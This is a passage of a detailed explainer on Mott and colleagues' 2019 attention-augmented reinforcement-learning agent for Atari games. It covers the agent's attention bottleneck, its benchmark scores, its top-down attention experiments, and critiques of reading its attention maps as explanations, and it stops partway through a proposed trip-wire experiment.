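# Mott et al.'s attention-augmented agents for interpretable reinforcement learning

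## The problem the paper addressed and the ideas it built on

An attention-augmented agent is a program that learns a task by trial and error and processes each picture of its surroundings as a few weighted summaries. The weights set how much each part of the picture contributes, and researchers can overlay them on the picture as a map. Alex Mott, Daniel Zoran, Mike Chrzanowski, Daan Wierstra and Danilo J. Rezende of DeepMind in London described such an agent in a June 2019 preprint and presented it that December in Vancouver at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Their agent, which some later papers call S3TA, plays Atari video games.

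Researchers usually find out what a neural network relies on by training it first and analysing it afterwards. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) claim that building attention into the agent is more direct, allowing "direct observation of the information used by the agent to select its actions". But an attention map doesn't by itself show that the agent used the information it attended to. If the map is bright over a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man, features from that spot dominate one of the agent's summaries. This doesn't establish whether those features changed the agent's choice of move, or what part they played in its strategy. The agent might be fleeing the ghost, or only predicting how the game will go.

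### Learning to play Atari games

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards to choose actions that earn more reward over time. In an Atari game, it receives the screen image, chooses a joystick action and earns points. It chooses using a policy, which gives each available action a probability, such as 70% for left, 20% for right and 10% for firing. Many agents also learn a value estimate, which predicts the reward still to come. This estimate can change separately from the policy. When ghosts close in on both sides, for example, the value estimate may fall sharply while the policy hardly changes.

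Agents that play from the screen compute both quantities with neural networks, usually of two types. A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the frame and produces a grid of features, with a list of numbers for each region. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one step to the next, which gives the agent a memory. The most common type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), whose learned gates control what the state keeps and drops. Memory matters even in simple games, because a single frame of Breakout shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving.

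The games come from a research platform that Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), and 57 of them became the standard test. Part of their appeal, as Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57*, is that independent designers made them for human players, so no experimenter could tilt them towards a favoured method. Points in one game mean nothing in another, however, so researchers convert them to a human-normalised score. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, use the standard formula:

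human-normalised score = 100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

If random play earns 200 points and the human reference player 1,200, an agent with 2,200 points scores 200%. The human reference is rough. *The Arcade Learning Environment* warned that people often play without trying to maximise their score and bring knowledge that no general-purpose agent has. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues add that the reference scores may understate what people can do. With those reservations, playing well was no longer the hard part by 2019, since R2D2, an agent from 2018, had passed 100% on 52 of the 57 games.

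### Saliency maps and two complaints about them

An agent's high score doesn't show what the agent relied on to get it. The established tool for finding this out was the saliency map, a picture of how strongly a trained network's output depends on each part of its input. Mott and colleagues had in mind the version from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017), and later ran it on their own agent.

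The method is simple. Take a frame and blur one small spot, so that the blur is strongest at the centre and fades out over the surrounding pixels. Feed the altered frame to the agent and measure how far its output moves. Then restore the spot, blur the next one, and carry on until the blurs have covered the frame. In the notation of Mott and colleagues, where X is the original frame and X′ is the frame blurred at position (i, j), the saliency of that position for the policy π is

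S(i, j) = 0.5 ‖π(X′) − π(X)‖²

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so the formula squares the change in each action's probability, adds the squares and halves the total. A twin formula replaces the policy with the value estimate V:

S_V(i, j) = 0.5 ‖V(X′) − V(X)‖²

If blurring the ball shifts the policy's probabilities from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the changes are −0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, and the saliency at the ball is 0.13. If blurring an empty corner shifts the original probabilities only to 0.69, 0.2 and 0.11, the saliency there is 0.0001, so the map is bright at the ball and dark in the corner.

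Greydanus and colleagues compared the raw scores that the network computes for each action, rather than the resulting probabilities, because this gave sharper maps. When an agent is nearly certain of its move, a blur can change the raw scores noticeably while barely changing the probabilities. They also applied the blur at only every fifth pixel in each direction to save computation, since each blur requires another pass through the network.

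There was decent evidence that saliency maps could show what an agent relied on. Greydanus and colleagues planted "hint pixels" at the top of the frame that gave away the move an expert agent would make, and trained agents to predict that move. They gave control agents random hints instead. The two kinds of agent played indistinguishably but could be told apart by their saliency maps in all three games tested. They also showed 31 students videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout. The share who picked the agent that relied on the hints as the one with the more robust strategy was 48.4% without maps and 25.8% with them.

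Mott and colleagues made two complaints all the same. One was that saliency maps may be difficult to interpret. They did not spell this out, but a case from Pong in the earlier paper illustrates it. As the ball approached, the agent's saliency map lit up its own paddle and hardly anything else, the ball included. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a rehearsed series of moves. That may be right. But their method blurs only the latest frame, and the agent had an LSTM, so it could also have been following the ball's path from memory. The map alone does not decide between the two. (They did try shrinking the LSTM's state by 1% to see when memory mattered, and called the results preliminary.)

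The other complaint was that saliency maps cannot reveal decisions that rest on something absent from the frame. For example, Ms. Pac-Man might turn into a corridor because no ghost is in it. Blurring a patch of the empty corridor barely changes how it looks, so the policy barely changes and the patch appears dark on the saliency map, even though its emptiness was the reason for the turn. An attention map avoids this problem because an agent can place weight on an empty spot as easily as on a full one. The complaint is fair against blurring but weaker against altering the input in general, since a researcher could paste a ghost into the corridor and see whether the policy changed.

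### Kinds of explanation and kinds of attention

Blurring is a post-hoc method. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, use that term for techniques that a researcher applies to a trained model without affecting the model or its training. They contrast it with built-in saliency, which comes from a special construction inside the model. Anyone can blur frames for an existing Atari agent, whoever trained it. The attention agent's maps consist of numbers that the agent computes while choosing each action, so an agent without the attention mechanism can't produce them.

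The attention agent's "built-in" maps make only part of it transparent. They show where the summaries came from, but an ordinary neural network still turns the summaries into actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reserves the related word "intrinsic" for policies that a person can interpret by their form, such as a set of rules, so the word does not apply to this agent.

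Attention can be soft or hard, and Mott and colleagues chose the soft form. *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015), a paper on writing captions for images, set out both. In both forms, the network gives every location a weight, and the weights sum to one. Soft attention returns the weighted average of the features at all locations. Hard attention uses the weights as probabilities to draw one location and returns only that location's features. With weights of 0.7 on the ball, 0.2 on the paddle and 0.1 on the wall, soft attention returns a blend of features that is mostly ball, whereas hard attention returns only the ball's features 70% of the time and only the paddle's or the wall's otherwise. Soft attention is easier to train because the average changes smoothly with the weights, so standard backpropagation can adjust them. Standard backpropagation doesn't work through a random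 draw, so training hard attention relies on noisier estimates of which draws led to better results.

Attention weights can be set bottom-up or top-down. In bottom-up attention, they depend only on the visual features, much as a sudden flash draws a person's eye whatever the person was doing. In top-down attention, they also depend on queries from the agent's internal state, much as someone looking for keys scans a table differently from someone looking for a pen. A top-down agent can therefore give the same enemy a large weight at one moment and almost none at the next, depending on what has happened in between. The attention agent is top-down, and its queries come from its policy core, the recurrent network that drives the choice of action.

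### Predecessors and reception

None of these ideas was new in 2019. Xu and colleagues' image-captioning network already used an LSTM's state to direct soft attention over an image, so where it looked next depended on the words it had written so far. Within a year, Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to Atari games in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*. Their agent's LSTM weighted 49 regions of the screen at each step, and, like Mott et al., they said this would show where the agent was focusing when it made decisions. Results varied widely across the five games they tested. The version with soft attention averaged 7,263 points on Seaquest, compared with 1,284 for the standard agent without attention, but only 11 on Breakout, compared with 241. The version with hard attention did worse than the soft one on Seaquest, where it never learned that the submarine has to surface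 regularly.

The attention agent also drew on two later designs, the MAC network and the transformer. The MAC network, which Hudson and Manning (2018) presented in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, answers questions about pictures in a series of steps. At each step, a control unit attends to part of the question, and a read unit then attends to the matching part of the picture. A game provides no question, so the attention agent has to form its own queries. Its scheme of queries, keys and values comes from the transformer, which Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. In a transformer's self-attention, the queries come from the input itself, every position attends to every other, and the output keeps the layout of the input. The attention agent takes its queries from the policy core instead and compresses the frame into answers that keep no spatial layout, only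 whatever position information the features carry. Mott and colleagues name MAC and the captioning network as their closest relatives, but point out that neither had to track motion or store absolute positions, both of which an Atari player needs to do.

Mott et al. combined these ideas in a form suited to reinforcement learning, tested the result on far more games than before, and examined the resulting maps at length. Nikulin and colleagues later compiled a table of work on built-in saliency, which lists all 57 Atari games for the attention agent and between three and ten environments for each of the eight other earlier entries.

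The three reviews that NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper largely agree about which parts of it deserve credit. One reviewer found the attention mechanism "not quite novel" but considered its use in reinforcement learning new, and named interpretability as the most important aspect of the work. Another thought the contribution "a bit incremental" and noted that the scheme for encoding positions was not completely new. The third described the model as a straightforward extension of query-key-value attention and praised the analysis as insightful. The paper's standing therefore depends heavily on whether it interprets the attention maps correctly.

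Built-in attention has since become a common way of explaining such agents. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, with a 2024 cut-off, and treats attention maps as one kind of saliency map. Of the survey's 32 works on saliency maps, 15 use attention mechanisms, ten perturb the input as Greydanus and colleagues did, and seven use gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. Saulières does not claim that this list is exhaustive, so the proportions are only a guide.

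Researchers have been slower to test explanations than to produce them. Of the 238 papers that Saulières places squarely within the field, 55 compare their explanations with another method's and 55 include a user study. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the attention agent among designs with built-in saliency. They find that researchers across the literature typically produce saliency maps for a few moments of play by a single agent, inspect them and describe a strategy, which leaves plenty of room to invent explanations after the fact. They cite a 2020 study by Atrey and colleagues, who found that researchers had verified only 7% of such claims by experiment.

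## How the attention bottleneck works and how well the agent plays

An assessment of the attention agent's maps starts with how the agent computes them.

### One frame through the agent

The agent receives each Atari frame as 210 × 160 pixels with three colour values each, or 100,800 numbers. Its vision core turns the frame into a coarser grid of features, using two convolutional layers that shrink it about eightfold in each direction and a convolutional LSTM that combines the result with what it kept from earlier frames. (Mott et al.'s main text mentions three convolutional layers, but their appendix specifies two.) The LSTM's memory is also a grid, so each cell retains mainly what happened nearby. The features can therefore describe motion, such as a ball travelling left, as well as shape and colour.

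The output is a grid of 27 × 20 cells with 128 channels, or 128 numbers per cell and 69,120 in total. Eight of the channels form each cell's key, and the other 120 form its entry in the value tensor. The agent appends the spatial basis, 64 numbers that encode the cell's position, to both, so each key has 72 numbers and each value entry has 184.

To form its queries, the agent feeds the policy core's state from the previous step through a small three-layer network. The result is 288 numbers, which make up four queries of 72, one for each attention head. A head first takes the inner product of its query q with the key K at every cell: it multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. This gives each cell a score. A softmax then turns the scores into weights:

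A(i, j) = exp(q · K(i, j)) / Σ exp(q · K(i′, j′))

The sum runs over all 540 cells, and the resulting weights are the attention map. The exponential exaggerates differences: a cell that scores 4 points more than another gets about 55 times its weight. Finally, the head uses the weights to average the value tensor V over the whole grid:

a = Σ A(i, j) V(i, j)

The answer, a, has 184 numbers. One weight multiplies all 184 channels of a cell, so a head cannot take the colour from one place and the position from another. The four answers together hold 736 numbers, about 1% of the 69,120 that the vision core produced, and this reduction is the attention bottleneck. A two-layer network takes the answers, the queries, the previous action and the previous reward as input, and passes its output to the policy core, an LSTM with 256 units. A few more layers turn the policy core's output into the policy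 and the value estimate.

The queries depend only on the previous state, so the agent decides what to look for before it receives the current frame. The frame still affects the attention map because the keys come from it. If a new enemy appears, a query that matches enemies will put weight on it immediately. But the agent repeats each action for four frames, so it can't change the query in response until its next step, four frames later.

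The agent learns where to look from rewards alone, because its attention is soft and backpropagation can therefore train every layer. Mott and colleagues trained it with IMPALA, in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and a central learner updates the network from their experience. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so eating a pellet in Ms. Pac-Man counts as much in training as eating a ghost. The value estimate therefore predicts clipped rewards rather than game points.

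### Why the agent needs position channels

Each answer is a sum over the 540 cells, so shuffling the cells while keeping each key with its value wouldn't change it. Without position channels, a ghost on the left and an identical ghost on the right could therefore produce identical answers. The convolutional layers can do little to distinguish them because they apply the same filters everywhere.

The spatial basis supplies the missing information as fixed waves across the grid. For a grid of height h and width w, one of its channels is

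S(i, j) = cos(πui/h) cos(πvj/w)

where u and v set how quickly the wave rises and falls in each direction. Mott and colleagues used four even and four odd functions (cosines and sines) in each direction, and the 8 × 8 combinations make 64 channels.

Suppose a screen has three cells, with a ghost in the left one. Each cell has one ghost channel and one position channel, and both channels serve as key and as value.

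| Channel | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The query (4, 0) scores cells only by whether they contain a ghost, so it can be used to locate the ghost. The cells score 4, 0 and 0, and the softmax gives them weights of about 0.965, 0.018 and 0.018. The position part of the answer is 0.965 × (−1) + 0.018 × 0 + 0.018 × 1, or about −0.95, which means the ghost is on the left. The query (0, 4) scores cells only by position, so it can be used to check what is on the right. The scores are −4, 0 and 4, so the right-hand cell gets a weight of 0.98. The ghost part of the answer is about 0, which means there is no ghost on the right.

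With ghosts at both ends, the ghost channel is 1, 0, 1. The query (4, 0) then gives each end a weight of just under 0.5, and the position part of the answer is 0, which is the position of the middle cell, the only one without a ghost.

More position channels reduce this loss. For instance, in an added channel with the values 1, 0, 1, two ghosts at the ends give about 0.99, whereas a single ghost in the middle gives about 0.04, so the policy core can distinguish the two cases. The agent's 64 channels allow many such distinctions but not all of them, because 64 numbers do not determine 540 weights.

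Using more heads also helps. A head with the query (4, −4), which matches ghosts and favors the left, puts over 99.9% of its weight on the left-hand ghost. A second head with the query (4, 4) does the same for the right-hand ghost. Separate heads can also keep different objects from being mixed. If one head puts equal weight on a ghost at the left and a pellet at the right, its answer is the same as it would be with the two swapped, because it averages contents and positions separately. With four heads, the agent can keep four objects apart at once. To handle more, it has to blend some of them or attend to them in turn and remember them.

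### Scores on the 57 games

Such a narrow channel could easily have left the agent unable to play. To test this, Mott and colleagues trained a separate agent for each game and compared it with two baselines that have no bottleneck. Both baselines use a deeper vision network from the IMPALA work, a residual network with shortcuts between its layers. The feedforward baseline computes the policy and value estimate directly from that network's output. The LSTM baseline adds a 256-unit LSTM before this step and also receives the previous action and reward.

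| Agent | Median human-normalised score | Mean human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Attention agent | 407.1% | 1649.0% |
| Feedforward baseline | 284.5% | 1479.5% |
| LSTM baseline | 45.0% | 1222.0% |

These averages are consistent with the per-game scores for 56 games, leaving out one on which every agent scored close to zero. Over all 57 games, the medians are 401.1%, 275.0% and 26.2%, and the means are 1620.1%, 1453.5% and 1200.6%.

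The attention agent beats the feedforward baseline on 26 games, loses on 26 and ties on five. Mott and colleagues call it "competitive", which is about right, and its higher averages shouldn't be taken to show more than that. Six games supply almost half of its mean. It passes the human reference on 42 games, while the baseline does so on 44. The ties are not very informative, since neither agent makes progress in Freeway, Pitfall or Venture, and both reach the maximum score in Pong. Their shared 118.1% in Pong equals 21 points by the reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

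Although the tally is even, scores on some games differ greatly. The attention agent reaches 1844.3% on Berzerk, against 39.8% for the feedforward baseline, and 1138.9% on Amidar, against 50.9%. But on Chopper Command it scores 12.3% against 5885.2%, or roughly 1,600 points against 388,000 by the same reference scores. It also fails at Tennis (0.7% against 307.4%), Kangaroo (0.6% against 178.9%) and Battle Zone (2.1% against 151.9%). The last failure is surprising because Battle Zone was one of the six games on which Mott and colleagues tuned the training settings. However, they chose the settings that did best on the most games, which doesn't guarantee success on each.

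An agent that spreads its attention uniformly can do worse than a model without attention, because it loses information about where things are. One of the NeurIPS reviewers argued the opposite, and so thought that such failures should not happen. In the three-cell example, a weight of one third on each cell makes the ghost part of the answer one third wherever the ghost stands, and the position part is always 0. On the real grid, uniform attention gives each cell a weight of 1/540, and the averaging removes the layout. The baselines don't have to average this way, and they also have a deeper vision network. Training may make matters worse, because a cell with almost no weight contributes almost nothing to the answer, so backpropagation barely adjusts the features there. An agent that starts out looking in the wrong places could therefore have trouble finding the right ones.

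Another reviewer asked whether the maps show why the agent fails at games such as Chopper Command. Mott and colleagues' preprint does not discuss this. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* (2025), which proposes a rival design, lists Chopper Command among four games where the attention agent's maps are hard to understand. But the list also includes Boxing and Crazy Climber, and Mott and colleagues' agent scored over 600% on both, so a hard-to-read map is not a reliable sign of failure. The list is also based on the rival researchers' own inspection of the maps.

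The LSTM baseline is too weak to be a useful comparison. It scores 2.0% on Pong and 0.3% on Alien, where the same residual network without the LSTM scores 118.1% and 271.8%. Yet it has the best score of the three agents on Chopper Command, at 8622.1%. This pattern looks more like unreliable training than a general drawback of memory. The feedforward baseline is more credible. In *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), an IMPALA agent scores in the same range, with a median of 233% and a mean of 1655% over 56 games, although the two set-ups may differ.

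Even a good feedforward baseline can't show what attention contributes, because the attention agent also differs from it in having a shallower vision network, a memory in the vision core, a second memory in the policy core, and access to the previous action and reward. The missing control is an agent with the same vision and policy cores but no attention between them. Without it, the scores show that an agent can play many games well through the bottleneck, but not that the bottleneck helps.

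Mott and colleagues also trained one agent on all 57 games at once. Its scores were much lower, as they expected, and the attention version had no advantage. Its median was 26.4%, compared with 31.7% for a feedforward agent trained the same way.

### The test of top-down attention

In a more controlled experiment on the source of the queries, Mott and colleagues built two bottom-up variants of the agent, leaving the rest of it unchanged. The fixed-query agent learns its queries during training and keeps them constant during play. The other variant has no queries and weights each cell by the length of its key vector (the L2 norm), so the vision core alone determines what stands out. All three agents trained on seven games for two billion steps.

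| Game | Top-down attention | Fixed query | Key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 903.6% | 225.7% | 547.5% |
| Asteroids | 541.1% | 88.0% | 126.4% |
| Berzerk | 1153.9% | 285.3% | 334.1% |
| Enduro | 274.7% | 274.8% | 274.5% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 414.3% | 198.4% | 199.6% |
| Seaquest | 28.2% | 1435.9% | 49.4% |
| Space Invaders | 3512.8% | 1798.1% | 2395.2% |
| Mean | 975.5% | 615.2% | 561.0% |

Mott and colleagues report that agents without top-down attention do significantly worse on six of the seven games. The final scores show this on five, because all three agents tie on Enduro. That is still a good result, and the gaps are large.

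Seaquest shows the opposite pattern. Mott and colleagues suggest that its enemies appear in such a regular pattern that the game requires little sequential decision-making. That would favour both bottom-up agents, but only the fixed-query agent does really well. The attention agent scores 28.2% on Seaquest in this comparison but 546.5% in the main one, and the paper does not explain the difference. Chance differences between training runs or a different length of training could be responsible. The fixed-query agent would beat even the higher score, but the key-length agent would not. Mott and colleagues give a single figure per game without error bars, so a reader can't tell how much any score would change if the agent were retrained.

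A reviewer raised a different objection, that the top-down agent might do better only because its queries change over time, unlike constant queries. Top-down queries also carry knowledge of the task as a whole, such as which part of the screen the player has already cleared. To separate these explanations, the reviewer proposed a control agent that learns an attention map for each time step and uses the same maps in every episode, whatever has happened in the game. If this agent matched the top-down one, knowledge of the task would not be needed to explain the gain.

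The objection is weaker than it first appears, because the bottom-up agents' maps do change during play. Their keys change with every frame, and the convolutional LSTM carries information forward in time. But that memory spreads only between neighbouring cells, so an event in one corner cannot quickly redirect attention in another. The top-down agent can do this through the policy core. This difference makes the task-knowledge explanation plausible but does not test it. In the meta-review, NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper and asked for some of the experiments a reviewer had suggested. The preprint contains only the two bottom-up variants, and neither distinguishes between the two explanations.

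### What became of the design and of Atari

The best-known attempt to rebuild the agent is Lovering's (2019), made for a NeurIPS reproducibility challenge. The write-up, *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, outlines the code and recommends looking elsewhere for a modern implementation. It reports no game scores, so it does not provide an independent check on the original agent's scores.

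The original team applied the design to photographs in *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019). They named it S3TA, for soft, sequential, spatial, top-down attention, and used it to label images from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The model queries each still image up to 16 times before choosing a label. They wanted to know whether this made the model harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are images an attacker has altered slightly to make a network choose a wrong label. After training against such attacks, the 16-step model labelled 46.1% of images correctly under a 1,000-step attack, compared with 43.4% for the previous best defence and 36.2% for a standard residual network with the same kind of training.

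This comparison comes closer to isolating attention than the Atari one, because the S3TA model is built around a residual network of the same depth. It still doesn't isolate attention completely, because Zoran and colleagues also enlarged the network's final grid from 7 × 7 to 28 × 28 cells. With the grid held fixed and a weaker form of training, going from two steps to 16 raised accuracy under the same attack from 34.0% to 38.7%, with nearly all of the gain in the first eight steps. On unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, however, a simpler mechanism called squeeze-and-excite, which reweights channels instead of places, did better than S3TA on every measure.

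Atari scores have risen well past those of 2019. Agent57 beat the human reference on all 57 games in 2020. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the mean score of a later agent, LBC, at 11,236%, nearly seven times the attention agent's. Human world records average about 123,000% on the same scale. LBC reaches 76.67% on a measure that compares agents with those records and caps extreme scores. Researchers still use the games, often to study how much an agent can learn from limited play. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) tests agents on ten hard games after 200 million frames, a tenth of the training in the top-down experiment, and reports five runs per game with confidence intervals.

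## What the authors read from the attention maps

Mott and colleagues overlaid the attention maps on the game frames, watched their agents play and described the strategies they thought they saw. They accept that the maps "do not necessarily tell the whole story of decision making". Each description combines an observation of where the attention weights lie with an inference about why. In most cases, something else could have produced the same map.

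### Players, enemies and the score

In most games, the attention heads focus on the player's character, enemies, power-ups and the displayed score. Mott and colleagues infer that the agent has learned to attend to what matters for the task. They say it attends to the score because the score is important for the value estimate.

This is plausible, since the agent learned where to look from rewards alone. But the agent could also be using the score for another purpose, such as a clock to track how far into the game it is so that it can repeat a memorised series of moves. The score display would be bright on the map in either case.

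The maps are also less precise about location than they look. Each grid cell stands for 8 × 8 pixels, but its features draw on a patch of the current frame about 36 pixels wide, nearly a quarter of the screen's width, as well as on earlier frames. A bright cell next to an enemy may therefore carry information about the enemy itself. *Pay Attention to What and Where?* gives examples from the published videos, including Space Invaders, where one head's attention to the enemies is too far to the upper left and another's is too far to the lower left. The paper attributes the shifts to overlapping convolutions, which let one object affect several cells. The shifts were judged by eye, but the overlap is part of the attention agent's architecture.

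### Scanning ahead and trip wires

In Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, which take place in mazes seen from above, the attention maps show bright trails that start at the player's character and follow the corridors. Mott and colleagues infer that the agent scans possible routes to check that no enemies lie ahead. They report that when the agent sees a ghost, it produces or takes another path, and they call this forward planning.

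A simpler process could produce the same trails. Pellets line the corridors in Ms. Pac-Man, so a head that attends to pellets near the player would also trace the maze. Or the policy core may have already selected a turn, and the attention may just follow the route the agent is about to take. Even checking for ghosts need not involve planning, because an agent can avoid any corridor that contains a ghost without comparing where different routes lead.

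The bottom-up agents' attention receives no queries from the policy core, so it would help to know whether they produce similar trails. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Mott et al. agreed that a full comparison of strategies would be interesting, but said they had no room for it.

The "trip wires" are spots the agent watches before anything reaches them. In Space Invaders, two of them travel with the player's ship, one on each side. When a bullet crosses one, the agent moves the ship the other way. In Breakout, attention first spreads out around the ball and then narrows to a short line on its path. Once the ball crosses the line, the agent moves the paddle towards it. Mott and colleagues infer that the crossing triggers the move, and that the agent has learned how much time it needs to react and watches a spot at the right distance to allow for it.

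The crossing and the move would often coincide even if the crossing didn't trigger the move. A bullet that threatens the ship has to come close shortly before the ship needs to dodge. An agent that followed the bullet all the way down, through another head or the vision core's memory, could dodge at the same moment. In Breakout, the ball passes through every height on its way down, so it always crosses some line just before the paddle moves. Attention would also narrow if a head simply tracked the ball more closely near the paddle, so the narrowing doesn't show which explanation is right.

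### Content and position in Enduro

For the racing game Enduro, Mott and colleagues went beyond looking at the maps and calculated why each cell received its weight. A query has eight numbers that it matches against the content channels of the key and 64 that it matches against the spatial basis. They computed the two parts of the inner product separately:

what(i, j) = Σ q_c K_c(i, j), summed over the 8 content channels

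where(i, j) = Σ q_s S_s(i, j), summed over the 64 position channels

Each cell's logit, its score before the softmax, is the sum of a "what" term and a "where" term. To compare the two, Mott et al. took the difference D = what − where, clipped it to between −log 10 and log 10 (about ±2.3), and multiplied it by the attention weight A. They coloured the cell red if the result was positive, blue if it was negative and white if it was near zero.

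The limit of log 10 makes sense because the softmax exponentiates the logits. A cell's unnormalised weight is multiplied by exp(what) for the content term and exp(where) for the position term, so a difference of log 10 means that one factor is ten times the other. Suppose a cell has a content term of 3, a position term of 0 and an attention weight of 0.6. The difference of 3 is clipped to 2.3, then multiplied by the weight to give 1.38, a strong red. Multiplying by the weight keeps cells with low attention weights close to white.

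Over ten frames of Enduro, one head scans the horizon using both content and position, then relies mostly on content (red in the maps) as it tracks an approaching car. A second head relies mostly on position (blue) and stays on the road just ahead of the player's car, which Mott and colleagues interpret as a trip wire that moves with the car. A third relies mostly on content and follows the player's car and the score.

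The split is exact for the logits, since an inner product over 72 channels is the sum over eight of them plus the sum over the other 64. But it doesn't identify what the content channels encode. A red cell means that eight learned numbers matched the query, and those numbers might encode a car, any moving object, or an edge against a grey road. A blue cell can still reflect an object's influence, because the policy core can store the location of the player's car and adjust the position part of the query to follow it.

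The colours can also mislead because they depend on the difference between the content and position terms. Adding the same amount to one term in every cell changes that difference but leaves the softmax weights unchanged. For example, two cells with content terms of 0 and 0 and position terms of 0 and 3 have weights of about 0.05 and 0.95, and the second cell is correctly coloured blue. If both content terms were 6, the weights would be the same but the second cell would be red, even though the content terms are still equal. Subtracting each term's average over the grid before comparing them would remove this ambiguity, but the paper's formulas don't include this step.

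### The fish in Seaquest

In one experiment, Mott and colleagues tested whether the agent acts on what it attends to. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and shoots at fish, which appear in regular patterns. At the start of an episode, the researchers pasted an extra fish into the frames, coming from the left, where none appears at that point during training. They changed only the pixels, not the game's internal state, so the agent's shots couldn't destroy the fish.

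The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. It then turned back and fired again. One reviewer of Mott and colleagues' paper found this "extremely convincing".

The Seaquest test is better evidence than ordinary play because the researchers changed one thing and saw the agent change its behaviour in response to a familiar object in a new configuration. The agent could have failed to respond, as happened in a similar test from 2019. Annasamy and Sycara added a pellet next to a route their Ms. Pac-Man agent had followed in training, and the agent kept to the route without eating it.

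The paper illustrates only one sequence and gives no success rate, so it's unknown how reliably the agent does this. The agent's Seaquest scores also differed widely between the paper's experiments, so another trained copy might react differently. Mott and colleagues say that the agent turned back because it observed that the fish had survived, but a habit of shooting at any nearby fish could also explain the second shot. Because of the attention bottleneck, the fish could affect the agent's moves only through the heads' answers, but the sequence doesn't show which head mattered or whether the information came from the brightest cells.

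### Turning a map into a testable claim

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), the best-known critique of such readings, appeared a few months after the preprint. It searched 90 papers and collected 46 claims from 11 of them that used saliency maps, including attention maps, as evidence about an agent's behaviour. Forty of the claims were explanations of what the agent was doing, but only three came with an experiment.

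Six of the 46 claims that Atrey and colleagues list come from Mott et al. They cover the attention to players and enemies, the scanning, the trip wires in Space Invaders and Breakout, the attention heads in Enduro, and a comparison with saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues marked none of the six as tested by experiment. They left out the fish test, although they counted Annasamy and Sycara's very similar pellet test as an experiment. Their list therefore understates the evidence in Mott et al., but the fish test doesn't examine the scanning or the trip wires.

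To make such claims falsifiable, Atrey and colleagues propose a template:

{concept set X} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

A researcher then changes the game in a way that should leave the representation intact and checks whether the saliency and behaviour are as predicted. The researchers did this with ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets them edit the game state directly. Unlike blurring, these edits produce frames that look like normal play.

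One of Atrey and colleagues' three case studies tested the popular idea that Breakout agents aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. In the template, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball there. If so, the saliency should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. Instead, it weakened when they shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the pattern. This counts against a general ability to recognise tunnels, though the agent might still aim at tunnels in the places where it usually makes them.

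Another concerned the displayed score in Amidar, where the player walks along a network of passages and avoids enemies. The score was often as salient as the player, which suggested that the agent used it as a guide to follow similar paths in each game. Atrey and colleagues altered the display in four ways:

- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
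- They fixed it at a value from 0 to 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and subtracted between 1 and 20 at every step.

They ran 50 samples and tracked the first 1,000 steps. The changes reduced the agent's reward by differing amounts, typically because it died early, but the saliency of the score followed almost the same course as before. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274 for object saliency, a method that masks whole objects. Even the highest figure accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. (The text calls all but one of these correlations insignificant, whereas the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. They are weak either way.)

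The saliency maps for Amidar suggested that the agent was sensitive to the score, and it evidently was, but the maps couldn't show what role the score played. For the same reason, Mott et al.'s explanation that their agent attends to the score to estimate value is open to doubt.

Atrey and colleagues ran these experiments on agents without memory or attention, using three kinds of saliency map computed after training. They did not test attention maps, so their results are a reason for caution about this kind of inference but don't show that any particular trip wire is imaginary. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) likewise argue in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that explanations of complex agents can be plausible, confidently stated and wrong because nobody has a ground truth to check them against. They built exact copies of the Atari console in which every operation is known. These provide a ground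 truth for how the console turns joystick moves into pictures, but not for how a trained agent chooses the moves.

### An experiment for the trip wires

In the template, the Space Invaders claim becomes:

{the spot beside the ship} is salient ⟹ the agent has learned {to detect a bullet crossing that spot}, resulting in {a move in the opposite direction}

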